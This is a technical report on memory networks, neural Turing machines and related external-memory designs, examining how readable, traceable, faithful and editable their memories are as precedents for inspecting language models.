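# Memory networks, neural Turing machines and key-value memory as precedents for inspectable model memory

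## What neural networks lacked before 2014 and what makes a memory inspectable

Memory networks, neural Turing machines and key-value memory networks are neural networks with an explicit memory, a table of entries that the network reads, and in some designs also writes, while it runs. Researchers introduced them between 2014 and 2017, mostly for answering questions about short texts and for learning simple procedures such as copying and sorting. Most earlier networks had no such table. They spread what they learned over many numbers, and nobody could point to the number that held a given fact. A table looked more promising for inspection because a person could in principle read its entries and see which ones the network used for an answer. The idea came back after 2019 as memory layers inside transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, so the earlier work is relevant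 to whether such layers could help people oversee a model.

In this report, an external memory is a table separate from the network's weights, and a slot is one addressable entry in a memory. Parametric memory is knowledge held in trained weights.

### Weights and running state

A neural network consists of simple units, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the result through a fixed function. Training sets the weights. An algorithm runs the network on examples, measures the error of its output, uses backpropagation to calculate how the error would change with each weight, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After training, the weights normally stay fixed. In an image classifier, which treats every picture separately, the weights are the only memory, as Sukhbaatar, Szlam and colleagues point out in *End-to-End Memory Networks*.

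A network that reads text has to carry something from one word to the next. A recurrent network carries a vector, meaning a list of numbers, of fixed length. It recomputes this vector at every step from the new input and the previous vector:

h(t) = σ( W·x(t) + U·h(t−1) + b )

Here x(t) is the current input, h(t) is the running state, W and U are tables of weights, b is a list of offsets, and σ is a function that keeps each number within a fixed range. *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* (Lipton, Berkowitz and Elkan, 2015) describes the weights as long-term memory, which changes slowly and encodes general knowledge, and the temporary activations as short-term memory. If the network reads in a story that Joe left the milk in the office, it can store that fact only in the running state.

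Such networks are hard to train on long sequences because the effect of an early input on a late error is multiplied by the same recurrent weight at every step. For a single unit with a recurrent weight of 0.9, ignoring σ, the effect shrinks to about 0.00003 of its original size after a hundred steps. With a weight of 1.1, it grows almost 14,000-fold. According to Lipton and colleagues, attempts to bridge long gaps with recurrent networks still did no better than random guessing in 1996.

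Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published a remedy in 1997, the long short-term memory network or LSTM. Each of its cells carries an internal state forward through a connection whose weight is exactly one, so the training signal can travel back through many steps without fading. Gates, which are numbers between zero and one that the network computes at each step, control what enters and leaves. In the version with a forget gate, which dates from 2000, the state follows the rule

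s(t) = i(t)·g(t) + f(t)·s(t−1)

where g is the new content on offer, i is the input gate and f is the forget gate. With f at one and i at zero, the cell keeps its content unchanged. A further gate sets how much of the state the rest of the network receives.

The LSTM made it easier to retain information, but still stored it in a dense vector, in which nearly every number helps represent nearly everything stored. Suppose an LSTM with 100 cells has read twenty sentences. No rule assigns five cells to each sentence, and every new sentence may alter all 100 numbers. To answer a question, the network must have learned a computation that separates one fact from the others, and a person looking at the numbers has no labels showing what they represent. Weston, Chopra and Bordes (2014) complained in *Memory Networks* that such memory was "not compartmentalized enough".

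Facts in trained weights pose the same difficulty, as recent attempts to edit them show. Transformers store facts in a "distributed but partially localizable form", according to the *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026). The editing method ROME changes one table of weights so that the model gives a new answer to one question, but it has no explicit way to protect the other facts that share the table. The old fact may also survive the edit. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, studied edits such as making a model complete "Marie Curie discovered" with "krypton" instead of "radium". After ROME edits to the language model GPT-2 XL, the model preferred the original answer in only 0.2 percent of cases. They then trained a single mask that switched off 10 percent of the weights in the edited layer, at the same positions whatever the fact. On edits not used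 to train the mask, the model now preferred the original answer 82 percent of the time. The edits had mostly suppressed the old facts without removing them. The experiments cover two editing methods and three models of at most seven billion parameters, so some other method may well overwrite facts better.

### Matching a query against slots

These networks find the right slot in a table by similarity rather than by exact address, as ordinary computer memory does. They first turn words and sentences into embeddings, which are vectors learned during training. Words with similar meanings tend to have similar vectors. The simplest embedding of a sentence is the sum of its words' embeddings.

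To search, the network produces a vector called the query and compares it with each slot's key. The comparison is a dot product, which multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. The resulting score is high when the vectors are long and point the same way. The softmax then turns the scores into attention weights, which are non-negative and sum to one. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. Finally, the network uses these weights to average the slots' values, the parts that the slots return. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (Irie and Gershman, 2025) describes attention in the transformer with the same three steps.

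This example uses a three-sentence story from Sukhbaatar and colleagues, but the numbers are invented. The question is "Where is John?" and its query vector is (1, 2).

| Slot | Key | Dot product | e to that power | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary is in garden | (1, 0) | 1 | 2.72 | 0.114 |
| John is in office | (1, 1) | 3 | 20.09 | 0.844 |
| Bob is in kitchen | (2, −1) | 0 | 1.00 | 0.042 |

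If the values stand for garden, office and kitchen, this soft read returns 84 percent office with traces of the other two. A hard read would select the top slot and return "office" alone. Doubling the query vector doubles all the scores and raises John's share to 98 percent, but no weight reaches zero, so a soft read always draws a little on every slot. Designers accepted this because a soft read is smooth, meaning that a small change in any key changes the output slightly. Backpropagation can use that slope, which it cannot do when the network picks the maximum.

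### Associative memories, stacks and fast weights

Neural memories that match by content existed long before 2014. An associative memory stores pairs of patterns and returns one member of a pair when given the other. Poggio (2026), in *Associative Memory as the Core of Intelligence in Technology and Evolution*, traces the idea to David Willshaw and Christopher Longuet-Higgins around 1969 and to Teuvo Kohonen in the 1970s. Kohonen's version stores all pairs in one matrix. Each new pair's value is multiplied by its key and added to the matrix, and recall multiplies the matrix by a key.

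A matrix memory that stores the value 10 under the key (0.6, 0.8) and the value 20 under the key (0.8, −0.6) consists of a single row, (22, −4). The first key correctly returns 10 and the second returns 20, but a reader can't assign 22 or −4 to one fact, because each number combines both. Changing either number makes both answers wrong. Recall also becomes inaccurate when the keys overlap. With (0.8, 0.6) as the second key, the first key returns 29.2 instead of 10. John Hopfield's 1982 network, which recovers a stored pattern from a damaged copy, also spreads its patterns over shared weights. Poggio puts its limit at about 0.138 patterns per unit, or 138 patterns for a thousand units.

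Another group of researchers kept the memory outside the network, in a stack. A stack is a pile on which one can add or remove items only at the top, and a machine needs one to check whether brackets balance at any depth. Giles, Sun and colleagues (1989), in *Higher Order Recurrent Networks and Grammatical Inference*, connected a recurrent network to an external stack, a design that became known as the neural network pushdown automaton. Das, Giles and Sun (1992) developed it further in *Using Prior Knowledge in a NNPDA to Learn Context-Free Languages*. A symbol on their stack can be present to any degree between zero and one, which makes pushing and popping smooth enough to train. Sun, Giles and colleagues (1993), in *The Neural Network Pushdown Automaton*, argued for keeping the stack external because a network that imitates a stack inside its own state needs a distinct state for every possible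 content of the stack. With only two symbols and a depth of twenty, that already requires more than two million states.

The same researchers also inspected their trained networks. Das and colleagues ran all possible character sequences through a trained network, recorded the activations of its state units and drew the transition rules as a small diagram. Sun and colleagues report that the automata extracted for balanced brackets, for strings of ones followed by equally many zeros and for palindromes correctly classify unseen strings of any length. Extraction was easier because these automata had only a few states; Das and colleagues expected to need clustering for larger ones.

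Fast weights are connection weights that change while the network runs. Christoph von der Malsburg, and later Geoffrey Hinton and David Plaut, proposed networks that combined fast-changing and slow-changing weights, but according to Irie and Gershman, none of these early designs could learn how the fast weights should change. Schmidhuber supplied a way to learn this in the early 1990s. In *Learning Temporary Variable Binding with Dynamic Links* (1991), one network learns slowly in the usual way, and its outputs rapidly change the weights of a second network, which serves as a short-term memory. In one experiment, the second network had an input unit for the question "where is my car?" and three output units for three parking places. When the driver parked, the first network had to strengthen the connection to the right output unit and keep it strong through a series of distracting inputs.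 It learned this within 6,000 time steps. Because there were only three connections, anyone could tell where the car was by looking at their weights. Schmidhuber's follow-up, *Learning To Control Fast-Weight Memories*, adds that a single weight may be enough to store a piece of temporal information, where recurrent networks use a whole unit.

Larger fast-weight systems lose this legibility. Their usual update adds value times key to a shared matrix, as Kohonen's does, but a trained network produces the keys and values. Irie and Gershman show that, without a softmax, a table of slots that grows with every input gives exactly the same outputs as one matrix of fixed size. Separate slots therefore add to what the network can compute only if the read operation can separate them sharply.

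### Five properties of an inspectable memory

A memory can be inspectable in one sense but not in another. The division into the five properties below is this report's own, made to compare the designs.

An external memory is like a drawer of cards that a museum clerk uses to answer telephone questions. Each object has one card, with its name at the top and its room underneath. The cards are slots, the names are keys and the rooms are values. The clerk corresponds to the controller, the network that decides what to read from and write to the memory.

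A memory has *readable contents* if a person can tell what each entry stores. It has *traceable reads* if a person can record which entries the model used for a given answer. A memory can have one property without the other. For example, its entries may be in plain English when no one can observe which ones the model uses, or a log may list every entry the model used but people can't interpret what those entries store.

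*Faithful reads* require that the cards shown as used are the ones that caused the answer, so that changing them changes it. An accurate log doesn't guarantee this. A clerk with thirty years' experience may already know that the Greek vase is in room 4 and pull out the card from habit. The card is legible and the log is accurate, but the answer came from what the clerk already knew. One can test for this by changing the card to room 7 and asking again to see whether the answer changes.

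*Local edits* hold if changing a card changes only the behavior that depends on what it stores. Suppose the clerk relies wholly on the cards, and a curator shortens the heading "Greek vase" to "vase". The clerk may now draw that card for every question about vases, and the log will record each use. The same thing can happen in the numerical example above. If Bob's key is changed to (2, 2), its score against the query about John becomes 6, twice the score of John's key, so "Where is John?" returns the kitchen with 95 percent of the weight.

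A memory is a *complete store* if it holds the knowledge in question and nobody can recover that knowledge from the rest of the network. Anyone who removes a slot to make a network forget something depends on this property. A clerk who follows the card whenever there is one, even against personal recollection, passes the test of faithful reads but may still remember the room after the card is removed. A memory can also be a complete store without having the other properties. A new clerk who knows nothing about the collection has to rely on the drawer for everything, even if the cards are in a shorthand that no visitor can read.

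Research on editing weights has related tests with confusingly similar names. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) lists four: specificity (only the targeted fact changes), locality (the edit touches a small subset of the parameters), generality (the new fact survives rephrasing) and robustness (the model as a whole gets no worse). Specificity is the closest match to local edits. An edit that is local in the *KnowledgeDebugger* sense can still disrupt many answers, as changing the 22 in Kohonen's matrix does on a small scale.

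## The first Memory Networks, which stored facts as text (2014)

The first memory networks stored every statement they read as text, each in its own slot. Weston and colleagues at Facebook AI Research posted the design in October 2014, five days before the first paper on neural Turing machines. Their network picked whole sentences from memory rather than blending them, so a person could list which ones went into an answer. It learned to pick the right sentences from training data that marked them.

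### Four components and two reads

Weston and colleagues define a memory network as an array of memory slots and four components. The input component (I) converts incoming text into the form the network uses. The generalization component (G) updates the slots, and is called that because the network could compress and generalize its memories at this stage. The output component (O) finds the slots in memory that are relevant to a question. The response component (R) turns the question and those slots into an answer.

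In the version they built, the I component leaves the text unchanged, and G copies it into the next empty slot without altering earlier entries. If the text arrives as an unbroken stream of words, a small learned function first splits it into statements. The reason for storing raw text was practical and unrelated to inspection. Word embeddings keep changing during training, so stored vectors would become outdated. Weston and colleagues note that storing vectors would make sense after training because it is faster.

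O and R both rely on one scoring function, which measures how well two pieces of text match:

s(x, y) = Φx(x)ᵀ Uᵀ U Φy(y)

Φx and Φy turn a text into a long list of zeros and ones, with a one for each word that occurs in it. U is a learned table whose columns are word embeddings, so U·Φ adds up the embeddings of the words present. The score is the dot product of the two sums. Each word has three separate columns in U, so "Joe" can count differently in the question, in a sentence that the network has already retrieved, and in a candidate sentence.

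The network then makes up to two hard reads:

o1 = the slot i with the highest s_O(x, m_i)

o2 = the slot i with the highest s_O([x, m_o1], m_i)

Here x is the question, m_i is the text in slot i, and the square brackets mean that the network scores the candidate against the question and the first retrieved sentence together. With this scoring function, the second score is the sum of the candidate's match with the question and its match with the first sentence. R then scores every word in the dictionary against the question and the two retrieved sentences, using its own table U, and returns the highest-scoring word.

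### Training on labelled supporting facts

Since backpropagation can't pass through a hard read, Weston and colleagues showed the network which sentences to pick by labelling the supporting facts, the stored sentences needed for each answer. The training loss has one term for each of the three choices:

max(0, γ − s_O(x, m_o1) + s_O(x, f))

max(0, γ − s_O([x, m_o1], m_o2) + s_O([x, m_o1], f′))

max(0, γ − s_R([x, m_o1, m_o2], r) + s_R([x, m_o1, m_o2], r′))

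In these formulas, m_o1 and m_o2 are the labelled sentences, r is the correct word, and f, f′ and r′ are wrong alternatives that the training program samples at random. The margin γ was 0.1 in the story experiments. If the right sentence scores 2.00 and a wrong one 1.95, the term is 0.05 and training pushes the two scores apart. If the wrong one scores 1.50, the term is zero and has no effect. The second term always uses the labelled first sentence, even when the network would have picked another, so training corrects each read separately.

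### "Where is the milk now?"

Answering questions about a story also requires knowing the order of its sentences, because the latest sentence about the milk matters more than an earlier one. Weston and colleagues had trouble with scores that included a sentence's position, and got better results by comparing sentences in pairs. The network goes through the slots from oldest to newest, comparing each sentence with the best match so far. Each comparison uses the match scores and extra inputs that record which of the two sentences is older. On the second read, these inputs also record whether each candidate came before or after the first retrieved sentence.

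The table follows their example. The reasons in it are ones that the learned scores have to reflect; the network itself only compares numbers.

| Slot | Stored sentence | First read | Second read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Joe went to the kitchen | Leads at the start | Leads at the start |
| 2 | Fred went to the kitchen | Loses: no milk | Loses: not about Joe |
| 3 | Joe picked up the milk | Takes the lead: mentions milk | Loses: names no place |
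| 4 | Joe travelled to the office | Loses: no milk | Takes the lead and wins: Joe's last move before slot 5 |
| 5 | Joe left the milk | Takes the lead and wins: newer than slot 3 | Loses: names no place |
| 6 | Joe went to the bathroom | Loses: no milk | Loses: happened after slot 5 |

R receives the question with slots 5 and 4, and answers "office". One read could not have been enough, because the sentence about the office shares no informative word with the question and becomes relevant only after the first read retrieves a sentence that mentions Joe.

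Deleting slot 4 should make the second read of a well-trained network return slot 1 and change the answer to "kitchen", which is what the shortened story implies. Without slot 5, Joe never puts the milk down, so the first read should return "Joe picked up the milk", the second should return Joe's latest move, and the answer should be "bathroom". Deleting the sentence about Fred should change nothing. Weston and colleagues did not run this test, so these are predictions from the design.

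Even the prediction about Fred is not quite guaranteed, because deleting a losing sentence can change the winner when sentences are compared in pairs. This can't happen with plain scores. Suppose three sentences, oldest first, have match scores of 5, 4.5 and 3.8, and the newer sentence in each comparison gets an extra 1. The second beats the first by 5.5 to 5, and the third beats the second by 4.8 to 4.5, so the third wins. Without the second sentence, the first beats the third by 5 to 4.8. A log of the selected slots would not show that the deleted sentence had mattered.

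### Fourteen million stored facts

Weston and colleagues tested the network at scale by filling its memory with 14 million statements from Reverb, a collection of facts that software had extracted from web pages. Each statement is a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (milne, authored, winnie-the-pooh). The network needed to read only one triple per question, which it returned as its answer. Its F1, a score between 0 and 1 that combines precision and recall, was 0.72. Adding inputs that mark exact word matches between the question and the triple raised it to 0.82. Two earlier systems had scored 0.54 and 0.73.

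Scoring all 14 million slots for every question is slow, so "Memory Networks" also tested hashing, which sorts the slots into buckets and scores only those that share a bucket with the question. With one bucket per word, the network scored about 13,000 slots and ran 1,000 times faster, but F1 with the word-matching inputs fell from 0.82 to 0.68 because the network skipped slots that shared no word with the question. Grouping the word embeddings into 1,000 clusters, with one bucket per cluster, usually put synonyms in the same bucket. The network then scored 177,000 slots and ran about 80 times faster than without hashing, with an F1 of 0.80.

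These scores overstate how well the network could search its memory, because the test counted only answers that people had already marked right or wrong. Bordes, Weston and Usunier (2014), in *Open Question Answering with Weakly Supervised Embedding Models*, report that an earlier system had proposed these answers, some 48,000 candidate triples, for a set of 37 questions expanded by paraphrase to 691. Their model, which closely resembles the one-read memory network, scored 0.73 on these candidates but only 0.22 when it had to rank all 14 million triples. Filtering out triples without a matching phrase raised the second score to 0.57.

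Reverb also shows that facts stored as readable text can still be hard to interpret and edit. One entry is (churchill, leave-room-for, moment), whose meaning is unclear. Reverb lists Churchill under several names, including "churchill" and "winston-churchill", and holds many duplicates, so an editor who deletes a fact in one place may leave it in another.

### Simulated stories and errors that one can locate

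The story experiments used a simulated world of four characters, three objects and five rooms, with 3,000 training questions. In the hardest setting, the questions were about both people and objects, last mentioned up to five steps back, but the sentences needed for an answer could be up to 65 sentences back. The memory network with two reads and time information answered 99.9 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 29.0 percent for an LSTM. The memory network scored 44.4 percent with only one read, and 18.5 percent with one read and no time information.

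The LSTM was at a disadvantage beyond its memory because it learned only from answers. Weston and colleagues note that such networks cannot easily use labels for supporting facts. The memory network's 99.9 percent therefore reflects both its memory and the labels. Still, it reached 49.8 percent after only 100 training questions, well above the LSTM's result with 3,000.

Weston and colleagues attribute the LSTM's errors to forgetting and the memory network's to picking the wrong statement, though they give no counts. The memory network's errors are easier to trace. If it wrongly answers "kitchen", a person can see whether the first read picked an outdated sentence about the milk, the second picked the wrong move, or both were right and R chose the wrong word, whereas an LSTM's state offers no obvious place to look. The memory network's trace doesn't show why the wrong sentence scored higher,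 because the scores depend on U, a table of weights as opaque as any other.

The trace also covers only the reads. In a variant that answers in full sentences, such as "I think he is in the bedroom", an LSTM replaces R and receives the retrieved sentences. This variant was 91 percent accurate, far above the 14 percent of an LSTM alone but well below the 99.9 percent of the original version. Since the retrieval task is the same in both versions, most of the additional errors probably arise after the reads, in the LSTM, which nobody can inspect.

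### Adding facts after training

If a network stores knowledge in slots, people should be able to add to it without retraining the network. Bordes, Usunier and colleagues (2015) tried this in *Large-scale Simple Question Answering with Memory Networks*. They first filled the memory with facts from Freebase, a database that volunteers had compiled and checked, and trained the network to answer questions from those facts. Then they added all the facts from a second collection, Reverb, without changing the weights.

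The main difficulty was describing the new facts in terms that the trained network could match. Software linked 17 percent of Reverb's entities to entities in Freebase. For the other entities, and for all the relations, the network had to rely on the words in their names. When it ranked candidate answers to the 691 Reverb questions, it put a correct answer first 67 percent of the time. Random guessing gives 35 percent, and the original memory network, which had been trained on Reverb, reached 72 percent. The network could therefore use the new facts immediately, though somewhat less accurately than one trained on them.

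The same network got only 52 percent when trained without a large set of reworded questions, because people phrase the Reverb questions in more varied ways than the remaining training questions. Adding a slot supplies a fact, but the weights still determine for which questions the network retrieves it. Bordes and colleagues did not report whether adding 14 million slots changed the answers to Freebase questions, so the experiment shows that additions work but not that they leave other answers unchanged.

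For the same project they collected SimpleQuestions, 108,442 questions each paired with a Freebase fact. A prediction counts as correct only if the network retrieves the right subject and relation, so a right answer reached through the wrong fact doesn't count. The best version scored 63.9 percent.

### The bAbI tasks

The simulated stories grew into a standard test, the bAbI tasks. In a 2015 conference talk, Weston and colleagues said they had preferred toy stories to an existing set of 660 children's stories with questions because, when a model failed on the children's stories, they could not tell why. Every question might call for a different kind of reasoning. Weston, Bordes and colleagues (2015) therefore wrote twenty separate tasks in *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering*, much as programmers write small tests for each function of a program.

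A simulator resembling a text adventure game moves characters and objects around and describes the events in short sentences, with a vocabulary of about 150 words. It enforces rules, such as that characters can't drop something they aren't holding. Because the simulator tracks the state of its world, it can supply the right answer to each question and the supporting facts. Tasks 1 to 3 require one, two and three supporting facts. Others test counting, negation, pronouns, simple deduction, relative size or finding a route between rooms. Each task has 1,000 training questions and 1,000 test questions, and a model passes if it reaches 95 percent accuracy.

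The original memory network passed seven tasks and averaged 75 percent, against 49 for an LSTM. Several of its failures came from its design. It read from memory only twice, so it could not chain three facts. It scored text by adding up word embeddings, which ignores word order, so it could not tell "What is north of the bedroom?" from "What is the bedroom north of?" It got 47 percent on yes/no questions because the right answer depends on the combination of the question, the fact and the word "yes" or "no", and its scoring function only added up matches between pairs. An extended version read until it selected a special stop entry, took short word sequences into account and used a nonlinear scoring function. It passed sixteen tasks and averaged 93 percent.

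A network can sometimes answer these tasks correctly without doing the reading that the task's name suggests. In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) gave a later type of memory network the stories with randomly assigned questions. Its accuracy still exceeded 50 percent on fourteen of the twenty tasks. On the two-fact task it scored 86 percent, against 100 percent with the real questions. On the size task, it scored 91 percent when given the questions with no usable story. Labelled supporting facts guard against this to some extent, since they train the network to retrieve the right sentences even where a shortcut would produce the answer.

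*BABILong* (2024) hides sentences from these tasks in the text of books to test how language models handle long inputs. *Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) reports that frontier models had still not saturated the three-fact version in June 2026.

### How inspectable the design was, and what the labels cost

The original network stores sentences that a person can read, but its scoring function receives each one as an unordered collection of words. "The office is north of the bedroom" therefore produces the same input as "The bedroom is north of the office", so what a slot stores can differ from the information the network uses. Reads are traceable because one or two slot numbers identify all of an answer's sources.

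The case for faithful reads is strong for the stories. R receives only the selected sentences from the memory, and the simulator moves people at random, so the weights can't encode where Joe left the milk. On Reverb, the retrieved triple is the answer. The case is weaker when R is a network that has learned facts in its own weights. An LSTM trained on enough text might have learned that milk comes from cows and give that answer regardless of what the memory returned.

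The memory is a complete store for a new story, but probably not for general knowledge. Training on Reverb uses the slots but also shapes the embeddings. In the model that Bordes and colleagues built in 2014, "radiation" ended up close to "x-ray" and "iphone" close to "smartphone". Deleting the triples would leave those associations in the weights. Editing a memory would probably have only local effects, except where the model compares memories in pairs, but this hasn't been tested.

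All this depended on raw text, hard reads and labelled facts, and the labels took the most effort to provide. Sukhbaatar and colleagues trained the hard-read network on the bAbI tasks without labels, using a rule of thumb that the first sentence must share a word with the question, and the second must share one with the first sentence and one with the answer. Average error rose from 6.7 to 40.2 percent, and the number of failed tasks rose from four to eighteen. Later designs did not need the labels. *Scaling Memory-Augmented Neural Networks with Sparse Reads and Writes* (2016) reports a memory network that was trained without them and failed only one task.

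A simulator can label supporting facts automatically, but real text doesn't come with these labels. The bAbI paper itself acknowledges that they are a far stronger form of supervision "than is typically realistic". Bordes and colleagues got labels for SimpleQuestions by showing annotators a fact and asking them to write a question about it. That works only for questions that a single known fact can answer. WebQuestions, an existing dataset, included only answers, so they used software to pick a likely supporting fact by searching for one that contained the answer. This may not be the fact that a person would use.

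Questions that combine several sentences need more human effort. For *HotpotQA*, Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) paid crowd workers to write questions about pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs and mark the sentences they had relied on. One question is about the former band of a musician who died shortly before his next band's first album came out, and its answer relies on five marked sentences across the two paragraphs. Workers had to mark the supporting sentences for all 112,779 questions in the finished set.

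## Neural Turing Machines and the differentiable neural computer (2014 to 2016)

The neural Turing machine (NTM) learned to use its memory without labelled supporting facts. In *Neural Turing Machines*, Graves, Wayne and Danihelka (2014) of Google DeepMind used only soft reads, which let them train the network on inputs and correct outputs alone. They also let the network write to its memory, so the slots hold vectors that the network computes, which a person can't read as text. They worked out what procedure the network had learned by plotting where it read and wrote at each step.

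The neural Turing machine (NTM) is named after Alan Turing's abstract computer, which moves a head along a tape and reads or changes one symbol at a time. The NTM replaces the tape with a table of 128 slots, each holding 20 numbers. At every step, the controller receives the current input and what the memory returned at the previous step. It then produces an output and the settings for one or more heads. Each head is a group of controller outputs that determines a single read or write, and it has its own attention weight for each slot.

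### Soft reads and soft writes

Each read is a soft read over all slots:

r = Σ_i w(i)·M(i)

M(i) is the vector in slot i and w(i) is the weight on that slot. A write has two parts, which Graves and colleagues modelled on the gates of the LSTM. The head first erases some of the old content and then adds new content:

M′(i) = M(i)·[1 − w(i)·e]

M_new(i) = M′(i) + w(i)·a

The erase vector e contains numbers between zero and one, and a is the vector to add. The multiplication works number by number, so a head can change a few numbers in a slot and keep the others. The head erases an old number completely only if the weight on the slot and the matching number in e are both exactly one.

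### How a head finds its slots

A head computes its weights in four steps. It begins with a search by content, for which the controller supplies a query q and a positive number β, the key strength. (Graves and colleagues call the query a key.)

c(i) = exp(β·K(q, M(i))) / Σ_j exp(β·K(q, M(j)))

K is the cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It lies between −1 and 1, so without β the softmax could never concentrate on one slot among many. If one slot matches the query perfectly and the other 127 have a similarity of zero, the matching slot gets 2 percent of the weight with β at 1 and 99 percent with β at 10.

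Next, a gate g between zero and one mixes the result of this search with the weights from the previous step:

v(i) = g·c(i) + (1 − g)·w_prev(i)

With g at zero, the head ignores the search and stays where it was. The head can then move. The controller outputs three shift weights s, for moving one slot back, staying, and moving one slot forward, and the head applies them to a ring of slots in which the last is next to the first:

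u(i) = Σ_j v(j)·s(i − j)

Finally, the head sharpens its focus by raising each weight to a power γ of at least one and rescaling the results so that they sum to one:

w(i) = u(i)^γ / Σ_j u(j)^γ

Sharpening is necessary because the shift weights are rarely exactly zero or one. If a head focuses entirely on the middle of three slots, its weights are (0, 1, 0). Shift weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 blur that focus to (0.1, 0.8, 0.1). Sharpening with γ at 2 squares these values to get 0.01, 0.64 and 0.01, then divides them by their total of 0.66, which gives about (0.015, 0.970, 0.015). In a long memory, ten such shifts without sharpening would leave 29 percent of the weight on the original slot. With sharpening after every shift, that share settles at about 96 percent.

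Moving by position lets the network handle data whose content is arbitrary. A procedure that multiplies x by y must find the two numbers whatever their values, so it can't search for them by value. A head can also combine both methods by searching for one slot and then stepping to its neighbour.

### What an overwrite leaves behind

Blurred weights also affect writing. In the following table, three slots hold one number each, and a head tries to replace the number in slot 2 with 100. The head's erase vector is all ones.

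| | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the write | 10 | 20 | 60 |
| After a write with weights (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) | 19 | 84 | 64 |
| After a write with weights (0.015, 0.970, 0.015) | 11.4 | 97.6 | 60.6 |

With a weight of 0.8 on slot 2, the write erases four fifths of the old value of 20 and adds four fifths of the new value of 100, leaving 4 + 80 = 84. A second overwrite at the same weight would leave 4 percent of the old value, and a third would leave 0.8 percent. The write also changes both neighbouring slots, because each has a tenth of the weight.

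These residues complicate inspection and editing because a slot in this design doesn't always hold a separate item. A person who finds 84 in slot 2 can't tell that it combines 100 with an older 20. Someone who clears slot 2 to remove the 100 leaves a tenth of it in each neighbouring slot.

Content search can match a nearly erased slot as strongly as an intact one, because cosine similarity ignores the length of a vector. If a head erases 99 percent of a slot that held (3, 4) and adds nothing, the slot holds (0.03, 0.04). That vector points in the same direction as (3, 4), so a query for (3, 4) gives the slot as much weight as one that still holds (3, 4).

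Some recent language-model designs have the same problem. They store associations in one matrix, like the fast-weight networks of the 1990s, and update it with the delta rule. According to *Retrieval-Centric Deep Learning in Growing Nonparametric Neural Networks* (2026), this rule sets the stored value to λ times the new value plus 1 − λ times the old one. With λ at 0.8, a fifth of the old value again remains. *Erase-then-Delta Attention* (2026) proposes separate addresses for erasing and writing, because existing rules correct old content only at the address they write to. The NTM has this restriction too, since the same weights control where it erases and where it adds.

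### A copying procedure read off the memory

The simplest experiment was copying. The network received a sequence of random eight-bit vectors, followed by an end marker, and had to reproduce the sequence without further input. Graves and colleagues trained it on sequences of up to 20 vectors and tested it on sequences of up to 120.

They then plotted the weights of the read and write heads, with one row per slot and one column per time step. Each write focused sharply on one slot, and the focus moved along by one slot per step. During output, the read head visited the same slots in the same order, and the vectors it read matched the vectors that the network had added. Graves and colleagues summarized the procedure in pseudocode, which amounts to this:

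1. Move the head to a start slot.
2. Write each input vector to the current slot and move one slot forward.
3. At the end marker, return to the start slot.
4. Read a vector, output it and move one slot forward, repeatedly.

The plots show directly which slots the heads used, while the pseudocode is an interpretation. A network that follows the pseudocode should fail on sequences of more than 128 vectors, because the head would return to the start of the ring and overwrite earlier vectors. Graves and colleagues report that the size of the memory did limit the length of the copies, as this interpretation implies. An LSTM without external memory already deteriorated beyond length 20.

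The pseudocode also doesn't capture the network's errors. In the test with 120 vectors, the network output one vector twice, which made all later ones a step late. A program that followed the four steps exactly couldn't make this mistake, but a head that moves by soft shifts could make it by staying in place for a step instead of advancing. Graves and colleagues don't say whether this was the cause.

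In a harder version of the task, the network had to output several copies of the sequence, followed by an end marker. It read the stored sequence again for each copy. The plots show an extra slot with a high read weight between repetitions, and Graves and colleagues suggest that this slot redirected the head to the start of the sequence, like a "goto" statement in a program. After training on up to ten repetitions, the network could produce more than ten, but it couldn't keep count and emitted the end marker after every repetition beyond the eleventh. They think it failed because the input gave the number of copies as a single number, a format that doesn't generalize easily beyond the range seen in training. The read weights clearly show the loop, but not where the network stored its count.

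### Item codes, a sorting rule and a misplaced count

In the associative recall task, the network read a list of items, each made of three six-bit vectors, then received one of them again and had to output the item that came next. The version with a feedforward controller, which keeps no state of its own, was almost perfect on lists of up to 12 items after training on lists of at most six.

The read weights alone did not explain how the network solved this task. On a test list, it appeared to jump directly to the slots of the right item, though nothing in the query item indicated where its successor was. The write weights showed that the network also wrote to memory at the marker between two items, adding a different vector each time. After the query, the network searched for the vector written just after the matching item, then moved one slot forward. Graves and colleagues concluded that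 each of these vectors was a compressed code for the preceding item. When that item came up as the query, the controller computed the same code and used it to search the memory.

The plots support this account fairly well, since the query used in the search corresponded to the vector written at the marker. A person can use them to work out what the code is for, but not how to read it or how the controller produces it from 18 bits. The detailed plots also come from a single test list, so the network may not always have worked this way.

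For the sorting task, the network received 20 random vectors, each with a priority between −1 and 1, and had to output the 16 with the highest priorities in order. Graves and colleagues chose 16 because they wondered whether the network would use a heap sort, a standard method that arranges items in a tree. The plots suggested that it used a simpler method, writing each vector to a location based on its priority and then reading the locations in order. To check this, they fitted a linear function from priorities to write locations, and its predictions closely matched the locations the network had used.

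A linear rule can't be the whole explanation. If it spread 20 random priorities evenly over 128 slots, at least two vectors would share a slot in about four out of five sequences. Either these collisions caused some of the network's errors, or another mechanism kept the vectors apart. The networks had several write heads for this task (eight with a feedforward controller and five with an LSTM), which may have helped.

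The remaining task was to predict the next bit in a 200-bit sequence. Each sequence came from a new, randomly drawn table of 32 probabilities, one for each possible combination of the previous five bits. The best possible method counts the ones (N₁) and zeros (N₀) that have followed the current combination so far, and estimates the probability of a one as (N₁ + ½)/(N₁ + N₀ + 1). The NTM came close to this optimum and did slightly better than an LSTM.

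The network's memory use resembled counting. Each time a given combination recurred, the network read the same slot and then wrote to it, and the vectors it added after a one were roughly the opposite of those it added after a zero. Graves and colleagues postulated that each slot held a running tally spread over several numbers. They also used the plots to explain one clearly wrong prediction, where the head appeared to have used the slot for 01111 when the previous bits were 01101, a difference of one bit.

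This example shows how a traceable memory can help with debugging. The output error could be traced to a particular read, and that read to a confusion between two inputs. But Graves and colleagues didn't test the explanation by moving the head to the right slot and checking whether the prediction improved.

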